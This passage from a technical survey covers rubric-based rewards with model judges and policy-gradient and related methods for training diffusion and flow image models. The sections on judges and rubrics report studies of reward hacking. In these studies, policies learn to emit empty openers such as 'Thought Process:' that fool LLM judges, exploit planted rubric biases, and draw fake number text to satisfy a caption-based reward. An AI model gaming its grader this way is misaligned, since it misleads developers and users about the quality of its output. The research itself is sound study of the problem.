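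Other researchers separate the two kinds of reward. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) classifies model judgements separately from tests and formal proofs, and warns that these judgements may drift from what people intend. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) rank ways of checking scientific claims, with formal verifiers at the top and model opinion in the bottom group.

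Unlike a single score from a reward model, a rubric reward can be inspected. A doctor can read the warfarin rubric, object to a weight, and check whether the judge marked the warning correctly. Rubrics can also cover things that exact checks miss. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes mathematics rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning even when the final answer is right, and reports that a mixture of verifiable and rubric rewards did better than either alone.

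### Approval for meaningless answers

A model judge can approve an answer that has no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, as summarised in the survey *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), tested judges on responses that consisted only of a symbol, such as a colon, or a stock opener, such as "Thought Process:". On average, Llama-3-70B approved them 81% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 67%, GPT-4o 15% and o1 6%. These are older models, but larger judges didn't reliably approve fewer of these responses.

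A policy can find these tricks during training. In one run, 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". In *AdvJudge-Zero*, another paper in the survey, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers. The judges in these experiments could compare each output with a reference answer, which is simpler than applying a rubric for good medical advice.

### Exploiting rubrics

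Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy has exploited. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases instead. They added 0.5 to a judge's rubric score whenever an answer had a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. They trained a four-billion-parameter model with each bias on each of two datasets, for eight runs in total.

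The policy exploited the bias in six runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It began exploiting a bias sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers, probably because training reinforced both together. The damage was sometimes large. Training on medical rubrics without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1.

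In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied judges without planted biases. They trained models with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. Every 25 training steps, they checked the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met and counted a mark as wrong if three frontier models all rejected it.

The share of wrong marks on medical prompts rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B. Both graders mistakenly gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion, credited points the answer never stated, and accepted a mention of the topic in place of the specific claim. If answer B in the warfarin example added "be careful with your medication" and the grader accepted this as a warning about bleeding, B would score 1.0.

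GPT-4o-mini was also the grader in *Rubrics as Rewards*, so those gains may be overstated. Some of the improvement was probably real, because in the new experiment the model trained with GPT-4o-mini improved on HealthBench until step 200 and had lost only a quarter of its gain by step 450.

The rubrics caused a second problem, which the stronger grader didn't solve. On medical prompts, judges that used the rubric preferred the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original model 85.8% of the time. When the same judges compared overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the original 78.4% of the time. Training had raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

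Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics mostly rewarded adding things. About 90% of the weight was on whether an answer contained some fact, disclaimer or formatting, and only 9% was on avoiding faults such as false claims. The trained models wrote longer answers with more claims, including more incorrect ones. No human readers compared the answers, so the evidence that they got worse also comes from model judges. But these judges often favour long answers, so their preference for the shorter original answers is more convincing.

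### How well the defences work

**Training the judge on known tricks** helps against those tricks. Gupta and Joshi report that in the *AdvJudge-Zero* experiments, this training cut the average number of false approvals per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that false approvals had caused. However, a new search still found symbols that fooled judges trained this way 9% to 31% of the time.

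**Better judges** reduce exploitation but cost more to run. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge cut the decline in overall medical quality from 2.26 points to 0.95. It is less clear whether having the judge reason before scoring prevents exploitation. Gupta and Joshi report that *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* found that policies exploited non-reasoning judges of every size. Policies trained with reasoning judges learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge used to check the results.

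**Stopping early** can limit the damage from a weak grader. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how probable the policy made those answers with and without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. It was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the three frontier models rated the policy highest, and computing it requires no outside judge. But the gap can't reveal an incomplete rubric. With the stronger grader, it kept shrinking to the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

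**Monitoring the training logs** can show when a model starts exploiting its reward. Wang and colleagues built an agent that compares early and late answers, looks for a suspicious pattern and searches for the step where it began. The agent detected all six exploited runs and estimated the starting step with an average error of 20 steps, while simpler monitors that read each step separately missed three runs. The comparison included only exploited runs, so it doesn't measure false alarms. Developers still have to fix the problem themselves.

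**Changing the rubric during training** makes it harder to satisfy with a fixed template. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly removes some criteria at each step and scores all the answers to a prompt on the remaining ones. This takes one line of code and no extra calls to the judge. It could be risky with a short rubric, since removing the criterion about the bleeding warning would make answer B the winner for that step. The method also can't penalise a fault that no criterion covers.

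**Adding criteria for faults** could help correct rubrics that mostly reward what a response includes, but someone has to anticipate the faults. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall criteria from their model-written rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect the criteria were too vague to help, because predicting a model's likely mistakes often takes human expertise. Mahmoud and colleagues propose making criteria more targeted and updating rubrics as the policy changes, but they haven't tested either.

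## Policy gradients for diffusion and flow models

The likelihood-ratio estimator needs the gradient of an output's log-probability, which a diffusion model can't provide for a finished image. Many sequences of partially denoised images could end in the same final image, and that image's probability is the total over all of them, which can't be computed exactly for realistic images.

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) avoided the problem in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), uses the probability of the path, which is the whole sequence of images from pure noise to finished picture. Every path ends in exactly one image, so the average reward over paths equals the average reward over images. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) independently developed nearly the same method in *DPOK*.

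### Each denoising step as an action

Both methods treat image generation as a series of decisions, which reinforcement learning researchers call a Markov decision process.

| Element | What it is in image generation |
|---|---|
| State | The prompt, the step number k and the current noisy image xₖ |
| Action | The next, slightly cleaner image xₖ₊₁ |
| Policy | The Gaussian distribution from which the sampler draws xₖ₊₁ |
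| Reward | The score of the finished image after the last step, and zero before that |

The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, as with the tokens of a text. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the gradient becomes

∇J = E[ r · Σₖ ∇log p(xₖ₊₁ | xₖ, prompt) ]

Each term is easy to compute. At step k, the network predicts a mean μ, and the sampler adds noise with a fixed standard deviation σₖ. So

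log p(xₖ₊₁ | xₖ, prompt) = −‖xₖ₊₁ − μ‖² / (2σₖ²) + constant

Suppose the predicted mean for one pixel is 0.50, σₖ is 0.1, and the sampler draws 0.53. The derivative of the draw's log-probability with respect to the mean is (0.53 − 0.50) / 0.1² = 3. The update moves the mean towards 0.53 if the finished image scores above average and away from it if the image scores below average. The calculation treats the noisy images as fixed, so the gradient does not pass from one step to another, which avoids the memory and stability problems of backpropagating through the whole denoising chain.

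DDPO generates 256 images at a time, with 50 steps each, and compares each reward with the running average reward for the same prompt. Its better version makes four updates from each batch and clips the probability ratios, as PPO does. The clipping limit is 0.0001, far smaller than the 0.2 common in language model training.

Fan and colleagues added a KL penalty, which raises the original problem again, because the divergence between two models' finished images also depends on probabilities that nobody can compute. They proved that it is never larger than the sum of the divergences at the separate steps:

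KL(finished images) ≤ Σₖ E[ KL(step k) ]

Two models could take different paths to the same images, so the sum may penalise differences that no viewer would notice. But it always captures any difference in the finished images. When Fan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion on the prompt "A green colored rabbit" without the penalty, it sometimes produced over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes. They also trained with the penalty on 183 varied prompts, and the average ImageReward score rose from 0.13 to 0.58 while the aesthetic score barely changed.

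### The rewards of 2023

Black and colleagues chose rewards that were hard to express in a prompt. The first was JPEG file size. Captions rarely mention file size, so a model can't learn to produce small files on request. When rewarded for small files, the model removed backgrounds and smoothed what remained. Rewarding large files made it add fine noise, and eventually the pictures showed nothing recognisable.

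The second reward was an aesthetic score from a predictor trained on 176,000 human ratings. It turned realistic animals into artistic drawings.

For the third, the vision-language model LLaVA described each image, and the reward measured how closely the description matched the prompt. This required no new human labels. The prompts combined animals with activities. The original model never managed to draw one of them, "a dolphin riding a bike". Training on that prompt alone would probably have failed because there would have been no successes to reward, but the model learned it by training on easier prompts at the same time. Most images also became more cartoon-like. Black and colleagues suggest that LLaVA may recognise cartoons more easily, or that the original training images mostly showed such scenes as cartoons.

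DDPO increased the file-size and aesthetic rewards more than reward-weighted regression did, but it also exploited the LLaVA-based reward. When a prompt asked for a certain number of animals, the model learned to add text resembling that number to the image. One image showed eight turtles below the text "sixx ttutttas".

### Making a flow model random

Flow models present a second problem. Because their sampler is deterministic, there is no distribution over actions to adjust. The starting noise varies, but the policy has no control over it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved this by replacing the deterministic sampler with a random one during training. With time running from 0 at pure noise to 1 at the finished image, each step becomes

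x_next = xₜ + Δt · v − Δt · σ² / (2(1 − t)) · n + σ · √Δt · ε

The first two terms are the ordinary flow step. The last term adds fresh Gaussian noise ε, in an amount set by σ. The third term compensates by removing some of the old noise, using n = xₜ − t · v, the model's estimate of the noise the sample started from.

Without this correction, the image would become too noisy. For example, a pixel whose correct value is always 0 should contain noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 halfway through generation, falling to 0.4 after a step of 0.1. With σ = 0.7, adding fresh noise to the ordinary step would give 0.457. The correction reduces this to 0.415, and the remaining error shrinks as the steps get smaller.

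As the step size approaches zero, the random sampler gives the same distribution of images as the deterministic one at every time, so developers can train with the random sampler and then return to the deterministic one. The match also requires the network's velocities to be exact, according to *Blame Errant Words, Not the Canvas* (2026).

 

In practice, the steps are large enough for the random sampler to leave visible noise, which makes the reward model's scores less reliable. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (Savani, Kveton and colleagues, 2026) uses a different formula that weights the old and new noise so that the total noise is correct after each step. In the pixel example, the formula gives exactly 0.4. Training with this sampler raised rewards faster.

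Because each random step is Gaussian, the KL penalty has an exact formula. It is the squared distance between the means predicted by the policy and the reference model, divided by twice the variance of the added noise:

KL = ‖μ − μ_ref‖² / (2σ²Δt)

The rest of the method is GRPO, with 24 images per prompt. Every step of an image's path gets the same group-relative advantage.

Generating so many images takes a lot of compute, so Liu and colleagues used only 10 denoising steps in training and kept the usual 40 for the finished model. Images made in 10 random steps have blurred details and shifted colours, but GRPO only compares images within a group, and all of them have the same defects. The change made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward. Cutting the steps to five gave no consistent further gain. Too little noise slowed learning, and too much ruined the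 images, so that they all scored zero.

### Rewards from detectors and text readers

Flow-GRPO can use rule-based rewards for images. For prompts that ask for a number of objects, an object detector counts those in the picture, and the reward is

r = 1 − |number drawn − number requested| / number requested

If the prompt asks for four objects, an image with three or five gets a reward of 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. This partial credit helps when no image has the right count. For example, if a group of four images contains three, three, five and two objects, the rewards are 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, so the advantages are 0.58 for the first three images and −1.73 for the last. An all-or-nothing reward would give all four images 0 and provide no signal.

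For prompts about colour or position, part of the reward is for the right number of objects and the rest is for the right colour or arrangement. For prompts that ask for text, software reads the words in the image and counts the single-character changes needed to correct them. A sign that should read "OPEN" but reads "OPEM" needs one change in four characters, so it scores 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with these rewards. Its accuracy on GenEval rose from 63% to 95%, compared with 84% for GPT-4o. The largest gain on GenEval was in positioning objects relative to each other, from 24% to 99%. Its accuracy at rendering text rose from 59% to 92%.

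GenEval's software finds each object, draws a box around it, identifies its colour and works out the arrangement from the boxes. It doesn't judge whether the picture is attractive or realistic, so a giraffe with five legs can still count as one giraffe. The text reader checks only the letters. The table shows how much these checks can miss. Its last three columns give automatic quality scores on a separate set of prompts.

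| Model | GenEval | Freedom from visual defects (DeQA) | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.63 | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
| Trained without KL penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 |
| Trained with KL penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 |

The detector gives the two trained models equal scores, but one makes much worse pictures. The KL penalty prevented most of this damage but made training longer. With a human-preference reward, removing the penalty instead made the pictures for each prompt nearly identical.

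The same software supplied the reward and the test score, so any detector mistakes the model learned to exploit would have raised both. Other tests suggest much of the improvement was real. Accuracy on 20 kinds of object left out of training rose from 64% to 90%. After training with two to four objects, the model drew five or six objects correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%. On T2I-CompBench++, a test with quite different objects and relationships, the score for two-dimensional arrangement rose from 0.285 to 0.545, although the texture score fell slightly.

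### One reward for every step

Flow-GRPO's main weakness is that it gives every denoising step the same credit. Savani and colleagues identify two problems with this. First, a badly placed object lowers the advantage equally for the early steps that placed it and the late steps that drew its texture. Second, if later steps repair an early mistake, a high final reward reinforces the mistake along with the repair.

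Stepwise-Flow-GRPO estimates the reward after every step. From each noisy image, it runs five quick deterministic steps to predict the finished image, and the reward model scores the prediction. The credit for a step is the change in this score. If the predicted reward goes from 0.2 to 0.5, then 0.4, then 0.9, the three steps get credits of 0.3, −0.1 and 0.5, which add up to the total improvement of 0.7. All the paths in a group start from the same noise, so differences between them come only from the random steps.

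A step may lower the predicted reward while preparing for a larger gain later. Savani and colleagues tried giving each step some credit for the gains that followed, but the simpler rule worked better. Their method raised rewards faster than Flow-GRPO in all four training settings and finished higher in three. Rewards also rose faster per hour of training, despite the extra scoring. The finished model improved modestly. After training on PickScore with the usual sampling settings, their model scored 0.71 on GenEval, against 0.68 for Flow-GRPO. With prompt guidance turned off, both scored 0.60.

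*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers, describes another approach, in which several paths share their early steps and then branch. Differences in the final rewards therefore reflect what happened after the branch. According to the survey, one such method, BranchGRPO, cuts training time by 55% relative to DanceGRPO.

Credit can also vary across the image. *ReSC-Flow-GRPO* (2026) splits the log-probability of each step by image region, so that a fault in one region need not penalise the others.

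### Adding noise at only a few steps

Making only a few sampling steps random is a way to assign credit more precisely with less computation. *Flow-Factory* (Ping, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes MixGRPO, which adds noise at one or two chosen steps and uses the deterministic sampler for the others. If the images in a group share their starting noise, any difference in reward must come from the random steps. The update also needs to process only those steps, which reduces the computation.

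*DeFlowCritic* (2026) measured the speedup. Full Flow-GRPO, trained on the GenEval reward, scored 23.4 on GenEval2, a newer and much harder test. A fast version scored 22.7 in a tenth of the time. The paper's own method, which adds a learned critic that scores the noisy image at each step, scored 21.4 in the same time as the fast version. So the critic doesn't account for the tenfold speedup, and it didn't improve the GenEval2 score.

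### Keeping the sampler deterministic

*Neighbor GRPO* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2025) objects to random sampling because it rules out advanced deterministic samplers that make good images in fewer steps. The paper also points out that Flow-GRPO's update is a form of contrastive learning. The update moves the model's prediction towards samples that led to good images and away from those that led to bad ones, as in the example of the pixel drawn at 0.53. The samples serve only as reference points, so they don't have to come from a random sampler.

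Neighbor GRPO slightly alters one starting noise to make a group of 12, and runs the deterministic sampler from each. It then chooses a few of the resulting paths as anchors. At every step, it assigns each path in the group a probability that falls with its squared distance from the anchor:

p(i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − x_anchor‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖xⱼ − x_anchor‖²)

GRPO uses these probabilities in place of the policy's. Raising the probability of a good neighbour means moving the anchor's path closer to it. The model never jumps between paths, so this is an inexact substitute for the likelihood-ratio estimator. Only the anchors need a backward pass, so updates take much less compute.

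He et al. compared the method with published MixGRPO models. All the models were versions of FLUX.1-dev trained on the same three preference rewards, which included HPSv2.1 and ImageReward but not UnifiedReward.

| Method | Seconds per training iteration | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixGRPO | 238 | 0.366 | 1.604 | 3.257 |
| MixGRPO-Flash | 129 | 0.343 | 1.409 | 3.148 |
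| Neighbor GRPO, 8 sampling steps | 45 | 0.366 | 1.640 | 3.334 |

The whole run took about four hours on 32 GPUs. In a study with 46 people, Neighbor GRPO's images won 72% and 61% of comparisons against two earlier methods. BranchGRPO, which He and colleagues also ran, took 249 seconds per iteration, slightly longer than DanceGRPO, but it used larger groups. The time savings reported for these methods depend on the settings.

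### Limiting the size of an update

Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-DPPO*, show that the ratio clipping in PPO and GRPO works poorly for flow models. If an update moves the predicted mean by d, and the sampler had added noise σ · ε, the logarithm of the ratio ρ is

log ρ = ε · d / σ − ‖d‖² / (2σ²)

The second term is minus the KL divergence between the old and new policies, which is the quantity that the limit should control. The first term is random and usually much larger. With a divergence of 0.02, the second term is −0.02, but the first has a standard deviation of 0.2. Two samples could therefore have ratios of 0.80 and 1.20 even though the policy had changed by the same amount, so whether a sample is clipped would depend mostly on the random term. The second term also pushes ratios below 1 on average, so clipping restrains updates from bad images too much and updates from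 good ones too little.

GRPO-Guard corrects the average but leaves the randomness. Flow-DPPO calculates the divergence directly, which takes almost no extra computation because both policies are Gaussian. It blocks an update only if the divergence is over a limit and the update would move the policy further away. Training collapsed when Ping and colleagues also blocked updates that would bring the policy back.

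They trained two models on GenEval2 and several preference rewards together. The table gives GenEval2 scores on the official test prompts. CPS is a sampler that, like the one from Savani and colleagues, avoids leaving too much noise in the image. Flow-CPS is Flow-GRPO with CPS as its sampler. DiffusionNFT doesn't use policy gradients.

| Method | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | FLUX.2 klein 9B |
|---|---|---|
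| Before training | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| Flow-GRPO | 39.9 | 46.8 |
| Flow-CPS | 44.6 | 47.1 |
| GRPO-Guard | 47.8 | 49.0 |
| DiffusionNFT | 42.5 | 47.3 |
| Flow-DPPO | 48.1 | 57.7 |
| Flow-DPPO with CPS | 51.6 | 55.2 |

Every method greatly improved both models, so training on this reward matters more than which method is used. On Stable Diffusion, Flow-DPPO's lead over GRPO-Guard is negligible unless Flow-DPPO is combined with CPS. On FLUX.2, the lead is almost nine points, and adding CPS lowered the score. The comparison comes from the paper that introduced Flow-DPPO and relies on automatic scores. Flow-DPPO also had the highest preference scores on prompts unlike those in training, which suggests that it did less damage to the models' other abilities.

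More accurate limits also let developers train on the same images more than once. When Ping and colleagues trained on each batch twice, Flow-DPPO kept improving, while Flow-GRPO and Flow-CPS levelled off or got worse. This could matter most for video, where generating each sample takes a lot of compute.

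## Learning from scored images without policy gradients

The policy-gradient methods for images need the probability of every denoising step, and most also need a random sampler. In a simpler approach, the model generates images, a reward function scores them, and the model trains on the finished images with its ordinary denoising loss, weighted toward those with higher scores. This requires no reward gradient, paired annotations or step probabilities.

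### Imitating the best samples

Reward-weighted regression multiplies each image's denoising loss by a weight that grows with its reward r, usually exp(r / τ). A smaller τ favours high rewards more strongly. With τ = 1, an image that scores two points above another counts 7.4 times as much. Rejection fine-tuning is a cruder method that keeps only the images scoring above a threshold.

The exponential weights come from the exact solution to the RLHF objective, which reweights the reference model's outputs by exp(r / β). A model that perfectly imitated images weighted this way would be the best policy for that objective.

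Black and colleagues explain that this only approximately maximises the reward of a diffusion model, because the method's justification assumes that training maximises the log-probability of each image, and the denoising loss gives only a bound on that quantity. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*, add that selecting high-scoring outputs works only if the model already produces enough of them. The weights are also never negative, so training can ignore a bad image but can't teach the model to avoid producing similar ones.

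In the 2023 DDPO paper's tests, DDPO beat repeated rounds of both methods on every reward compared when each used the same number of scored images. Exponential weights did no better than a simple threshold.

### How DiffusionNFT uses bad images

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, kept the denoising loss but added a way to learn from bad images. NFT stands for negative-aware fine-tuning. The method first turns each raw reward R into a probability r that the image counts as a positive example:

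r = 0.5 + 0.5 · clip((R − mean) / c, −1, 1)

The mean is over the images for the same prompt, and c is a normaliser. Suppose c is 0.75 and four images have raw rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, so their mean is 0.25.

| | R − mean | Divided by 0.75 | Positive weight r | Negative weight 1 − r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good image | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Each bad image | −0.25 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

If we sorted the model's images at random into a positive and a negative pile using these probabilities, a model trained on the positive pile would predict some velocity v⁺ for a given noisy image, and one trained on the negative pile would predict v⁻. The current model's images are a mixture of the two piles, so its ideal velocity v_old is a weighted average of v⁺ and v⁻. The step from v⁻ to v_old therefore points the same way as the step from v_old to v⁺. This shared direction is the improvement that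 DiffusionNFT tries to learn.

It does so with one network, v_θ, and a frozen copy, v_old, that generates the images. From these it builds two predictions:

Positive: v_θ⁺ = (1 − ζ) · v_old + ζ · v_θ

Negative: v_θ⁻ = (1 + ζ) · v_old − ζ · v_θ

The software adds noise to a finished image, as in ordinary training, which gives a true velocity v (the image minus the noise). The loss is

r · ‖v_θ⁺ − v‖² + (1 − r) · ‖v_θ⁻ − v‖²

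When the network's prediction v_θ moves away from v_old, the negative prediction v_θ⁻ moves in the opposite direction, so fitting v_θ⁻ to bad images pushes v_θ away from them.

For each noisy image, this loss is lowest when v_θ equals

v_old + ((2r − 1) / ζ) · (v − v_old)

Let ζ be 1 and v_old be 0.5 for one pixel. If a good image has a true velocity of 0.8, its target is also 0.8, as in ordinary training. If a bad image has a true velocity of 0.2, its target is 0.6, which is on the opposite side of v_old from the true velocity and a third as far away. Setting ζ to 0.1 would put both targets ten times as far from v_old.

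The factors 1 and −0.33 have the same ratio as the GRPO advantages for these rewards, 1.73 and −0.58. But Flow-GRPO moves predictions towards or away from the random noise added at each step, while DiffusionNFT moves them towards or away from the velocity that leads to the finished image. DiffusionNFT can therefore use any sampler and needs to store only the finished images and their scores.

The frozen copy's weights are a moving average of the trained network's weights. When Zheng and colleagues instead replaced the copy with the latest network after every round, rewards rose quickly and then collapsed. When they updated it very slowly, training took impractically long.

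### Tests against Flow-GRPO

DiffusionNFT raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.24 to 0.98 within about 1,000 steps, while Flow-GRPO reached 0.95 after more than 5,000 steps. On four tasks, each with a single reward, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO in running time.

DiffusionNFT's speedup over Flow-GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because only Flow-GRPO used classifier-free guidance, which runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. The original model scores 0.63 with guidance and 0.24 without it. DiffusionNFT started from the lower score, so part of its improvement recovered what guidance would have supplied immediately. But it also saved computation by running the network once per step instead of twice.

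Later tests without guidance suggest that much of the advantage is real. In *DiffusionART*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that DiffusionNFT trained about as efficiently as their own method, which matched Flow-GRPO's 500-step rewards in a fifth to a tenth as many steps. But policy gradient methods have since improved, and both GRPO-Guard and Flow-DPPO beat DiffusionNFT on GenEval2.

Zheng and colleagues also trained one model on five rewards at once. It scored 0.94 on GenEval and 0.91 on rendering text, close to the scores of separate Flow-GRPO models trained for each task. Its score on ImageReward, which was not one of the training rewards, rose from −0.58 to 1.49.

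When the researchers removed the negative term, rewards collapsed almost immediately. They contrast this with language models, where rejection fine-tuning remains a strong baseline. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) has since extended the full method to generators that predict average velocities.

### A hidden source of instability

Wan and colleagues found that training collapses when it uses only the positive term or only the negative term. This is puzzling because both sets of images push the model in the same direction, so either should be enough. The researchers attribute the collapse to a mismatch inside the model.

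Suppose we add noise to the model's own images and compute the average true velocity for a given noisy image. An ideal model would already predict this average, but a real model's prediction differs from it by some gap e. Let g be the direction that improves the reward, and q the average r of the finished images that could have produced this noisy one. The pushes from the two terms are

Positive: g + q · e

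Negative: g − (1 − q) · e

Together: 2g + (2q − 1) · e

The part with e has nothing to do with the reward, and it vanishes only if q is 0.5 or the gap is zero. In the example with four images, q is 0.5 at pure noise. Late in denoising, the noisy image already resembles one of the four, so q is close to 1 near the good image and 0.33 near a bad one. This makes the factor on e about 1 near the good image and −0.33 near a bad one. These factors average to zero over the four images, but the pushes may not cancel because the gaps can differ.

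The moving average counteracts what remains, because the loss also pulls v_θ back towards v_old. Wan and colleagues tested this by removing the pull from the loss while still using the slow copy to generate images, and training collapsed. The right speed for the copy varies by task, and the default schedule was unstable for rendering text, for example.

Their method, DiffusionART, avoids the gap by not using true velocities in the target. For each prompt, it computes

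G = average of (R − mean R) · (x − mean x)

over the finished images x, then rescales G to a fixed size. In the example, G points from the average of the three bad images towards the good one. The target at every denoising step is v_old + G. A second update on the other half of the batch includes a pull back towards v_old that grows with the distance moved, and a mask blocks updates that would take the model too far.

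Using one direction for a whole prompt matches the ideal direction at pure noise, but it is crude at later steps because the direction doesn't depend on which image is emerging. The loss reduces this problem by giving noisier steps more weight.

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, DiffusionART was only about as efficient as a tuned DiffusionNFT. On FLUX.1-dev, it scored 0.97 on GenEval against DiffusionNFT's 0.85, but the researchers had not retuned DiffusionNFT for the larger model. The differences were bigger for video, as the table shows for HunyuanVideo, a text-to-video model with 13 billion parameters. The training reward was 70% prompt matching, 20% visual quality and 10% motion quality.

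| Method | Visual quality | Motion quality | Match to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.20 | 1.94 | 1.12 |
| Flow-GRPO-Fast | 3.15 | 1.87 | 1.67 |
| DanceGRPO | 3.92 | 1.21 | 1.69 |
| DiffusionNFT | 6.83 | 2.68 | 2.10 |
| DiffusionART | 8.97 | 4.22 | 2.11 |

DiffusionART reached a visual quality score of 5.5 during training in 63 GPU hours, while DiffusionNFT took 1,401. On a model that animates a starting image, DiffusionART's final scores were 11.2 for visual quality and 10.5 for motion, compared with 5.5 and 4.2 for DiffusionNFT. However, the same reward model, VideoReward, supplied both the training rewards and the final scores. The results show that DiffusionART raises VideoReward scores efficiently, but they are weaker evidence that people would prefer its videos.

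### The mirrored loss on a fixed collection

*FlowCPO* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses DiffusionNFT's mirrored predictions without generating new images during training. It fits v_θ⁺ to a fixed set of preferred images and v_θ⁻ to a fixed set of rejected ones. Here v_old is a slow moving average of the network being trained.

FlowCPO adds two squared errors, so its loss can't go below zero. A simplified form of FlowDPO, the version of Diffusion-DPO for flow models, instead subtracts the denoising error on rejected images, so its loss can fall without limit as the predictions for those images get worse.

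Han and colleagues compared two ways of using rejected images in training, evaluating on GenEval without guidance. Training on preferred images alone scored 0.59. Subtracting the rejected images' error at full weight lowered the score to 0.25, while the mirrored loss at full weight raised it to 0.78. At a tenth of that weight, both approaches scored 0.64, so the mirrored loss matters most when the rejected images have a strong influence. At ten times the full weight, both approaches diverged.

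The main comparison used guidance. With training images from the original model, FlowCPO scored 0.84 on GenEval, against 0.81 for FlowDPO and 0.74 for rejection fine-tuning. On text rendering, the scores were 0.87, 0.74 and 0.70. With images from other models, FlowCPO still had the best GenEval score, but rejection fine-tuning scored higher on several preference measures. Rejected images from another generator may show faults that the model being trained doesn't have.

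Rejection fine-tuning improved the model here, although training on positive examples alone had collapsed in DiffusionNFT. A likely reason for the difference is that the collection stays fixed here. In online training, the model repeatedly imitates its own new images, so its errors can accumulate.

FlowCPO's loss handles preferred and rejected images separately, so it could in principle learn from likes and dislikes of individual images. But Han and colleagues built their training data from pairs, so, as with Diffusion-KTO, it is unclear whether the method would work on feedback that wasn't collected as pairs.

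### Are these policy gradients after all?

Several 2026 papers fit the competing methods into a single formula but disagree about DiffusionNFT. Han and colleagues distinguish it from Flow-GRPO by the direction of the KL divergence that each method ideally minimises. In their account, Flow-GRPO uses reverse KL, which averages over the model's own outputs, while DiffusionNFT uses forward KL, which averages over the outputs of a target distribution. FlowCPO is possible because a fixed collection of images can stand in for the target's outputs.

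*Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives DiffusionNFT and advantage weighted matching (AWM) from the same policy-gradient objective as Flow-GRPO. The derivation replaces the random noise in Flow-GRPO's gradient estimate with an expression that has the same average but varies less. In a test on four prompts, the noisy estimate had 13.8 times the variance of the new one. AWM, as Ping and colleagues describe it, multiplies the ordinary velocity loss by each image's advantage.

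Xu and colleagues attribute the difference in efficiency to this variance, but their own experiment shows that it isn't the whole explanation. The less noisy estimate became unstable and failed until they also changed how they weighted the denoising steps. Their derivation assumes that v_old equals the average true velocity, which makes the gap e zero. If Wan and colleagues are right about the gap, the methods are equivalent only for an ideal model.

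Lee and colleagues give a formula that covers both DRaFT and Flow-GRPO, but they find that DiffusionNFT doesn't fit it exactly. DiffusionNFT is closer to reward-weighted regression with an added pull towards the old policy. Passaro and colleagues point out that this description leaves out the published method's rescaling of the loss by the size of the prediction error. The gradients agree at the first update but can differ afterwards.

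The common formula has already led to a practical improvement. Xu and colleagues estimated the direction from all the images in a group instead of one at a time, which cut the variance by a further 67.5%. With suitable step weights, their method learned text rendering three times faster than DiffusionNFT, but was only comparable on GenEval and PickScore.

### The four questions applied

The table applies the four questions from the background to how the main methods so far train the generator. A reward model may still need pairs, though it can also be trained without them. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trained one reward model on pairs and another on people's scores for single images, then used each to train an image generator with reinforcement learning. In the example images shown, the reward model trained on single scores led to better textures and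 fewer visual faults. The annotators' instructions also differed, so the label format may not be the only cause.

| Method | Reward gradient? | Paired annotations? | Fresh samples? | Likelihood of an output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with PPO | No | Only for the reward model | Yes | Yes |
| GRPO and its variants for text, with a verifier or judge | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| ReFL, DRaFT, AlignProp, LeapAlign | Yes | No | Yes | No |
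| DPO, IPO, SLIME | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Diffusion-DPO, FlowDPO | No | Yes | No | Approximated from denoising error |
| FestDPO | No | Yes | Yes | Estimated from samples |
| Diff.-NPO | No | Yes, but scoring models supply them | Yes | Approximated |
| Diffusion LAIR | No | No, it uses scores for a list of images | No | Approximated from denoising error |
| KTO | No | No | No | Yes |
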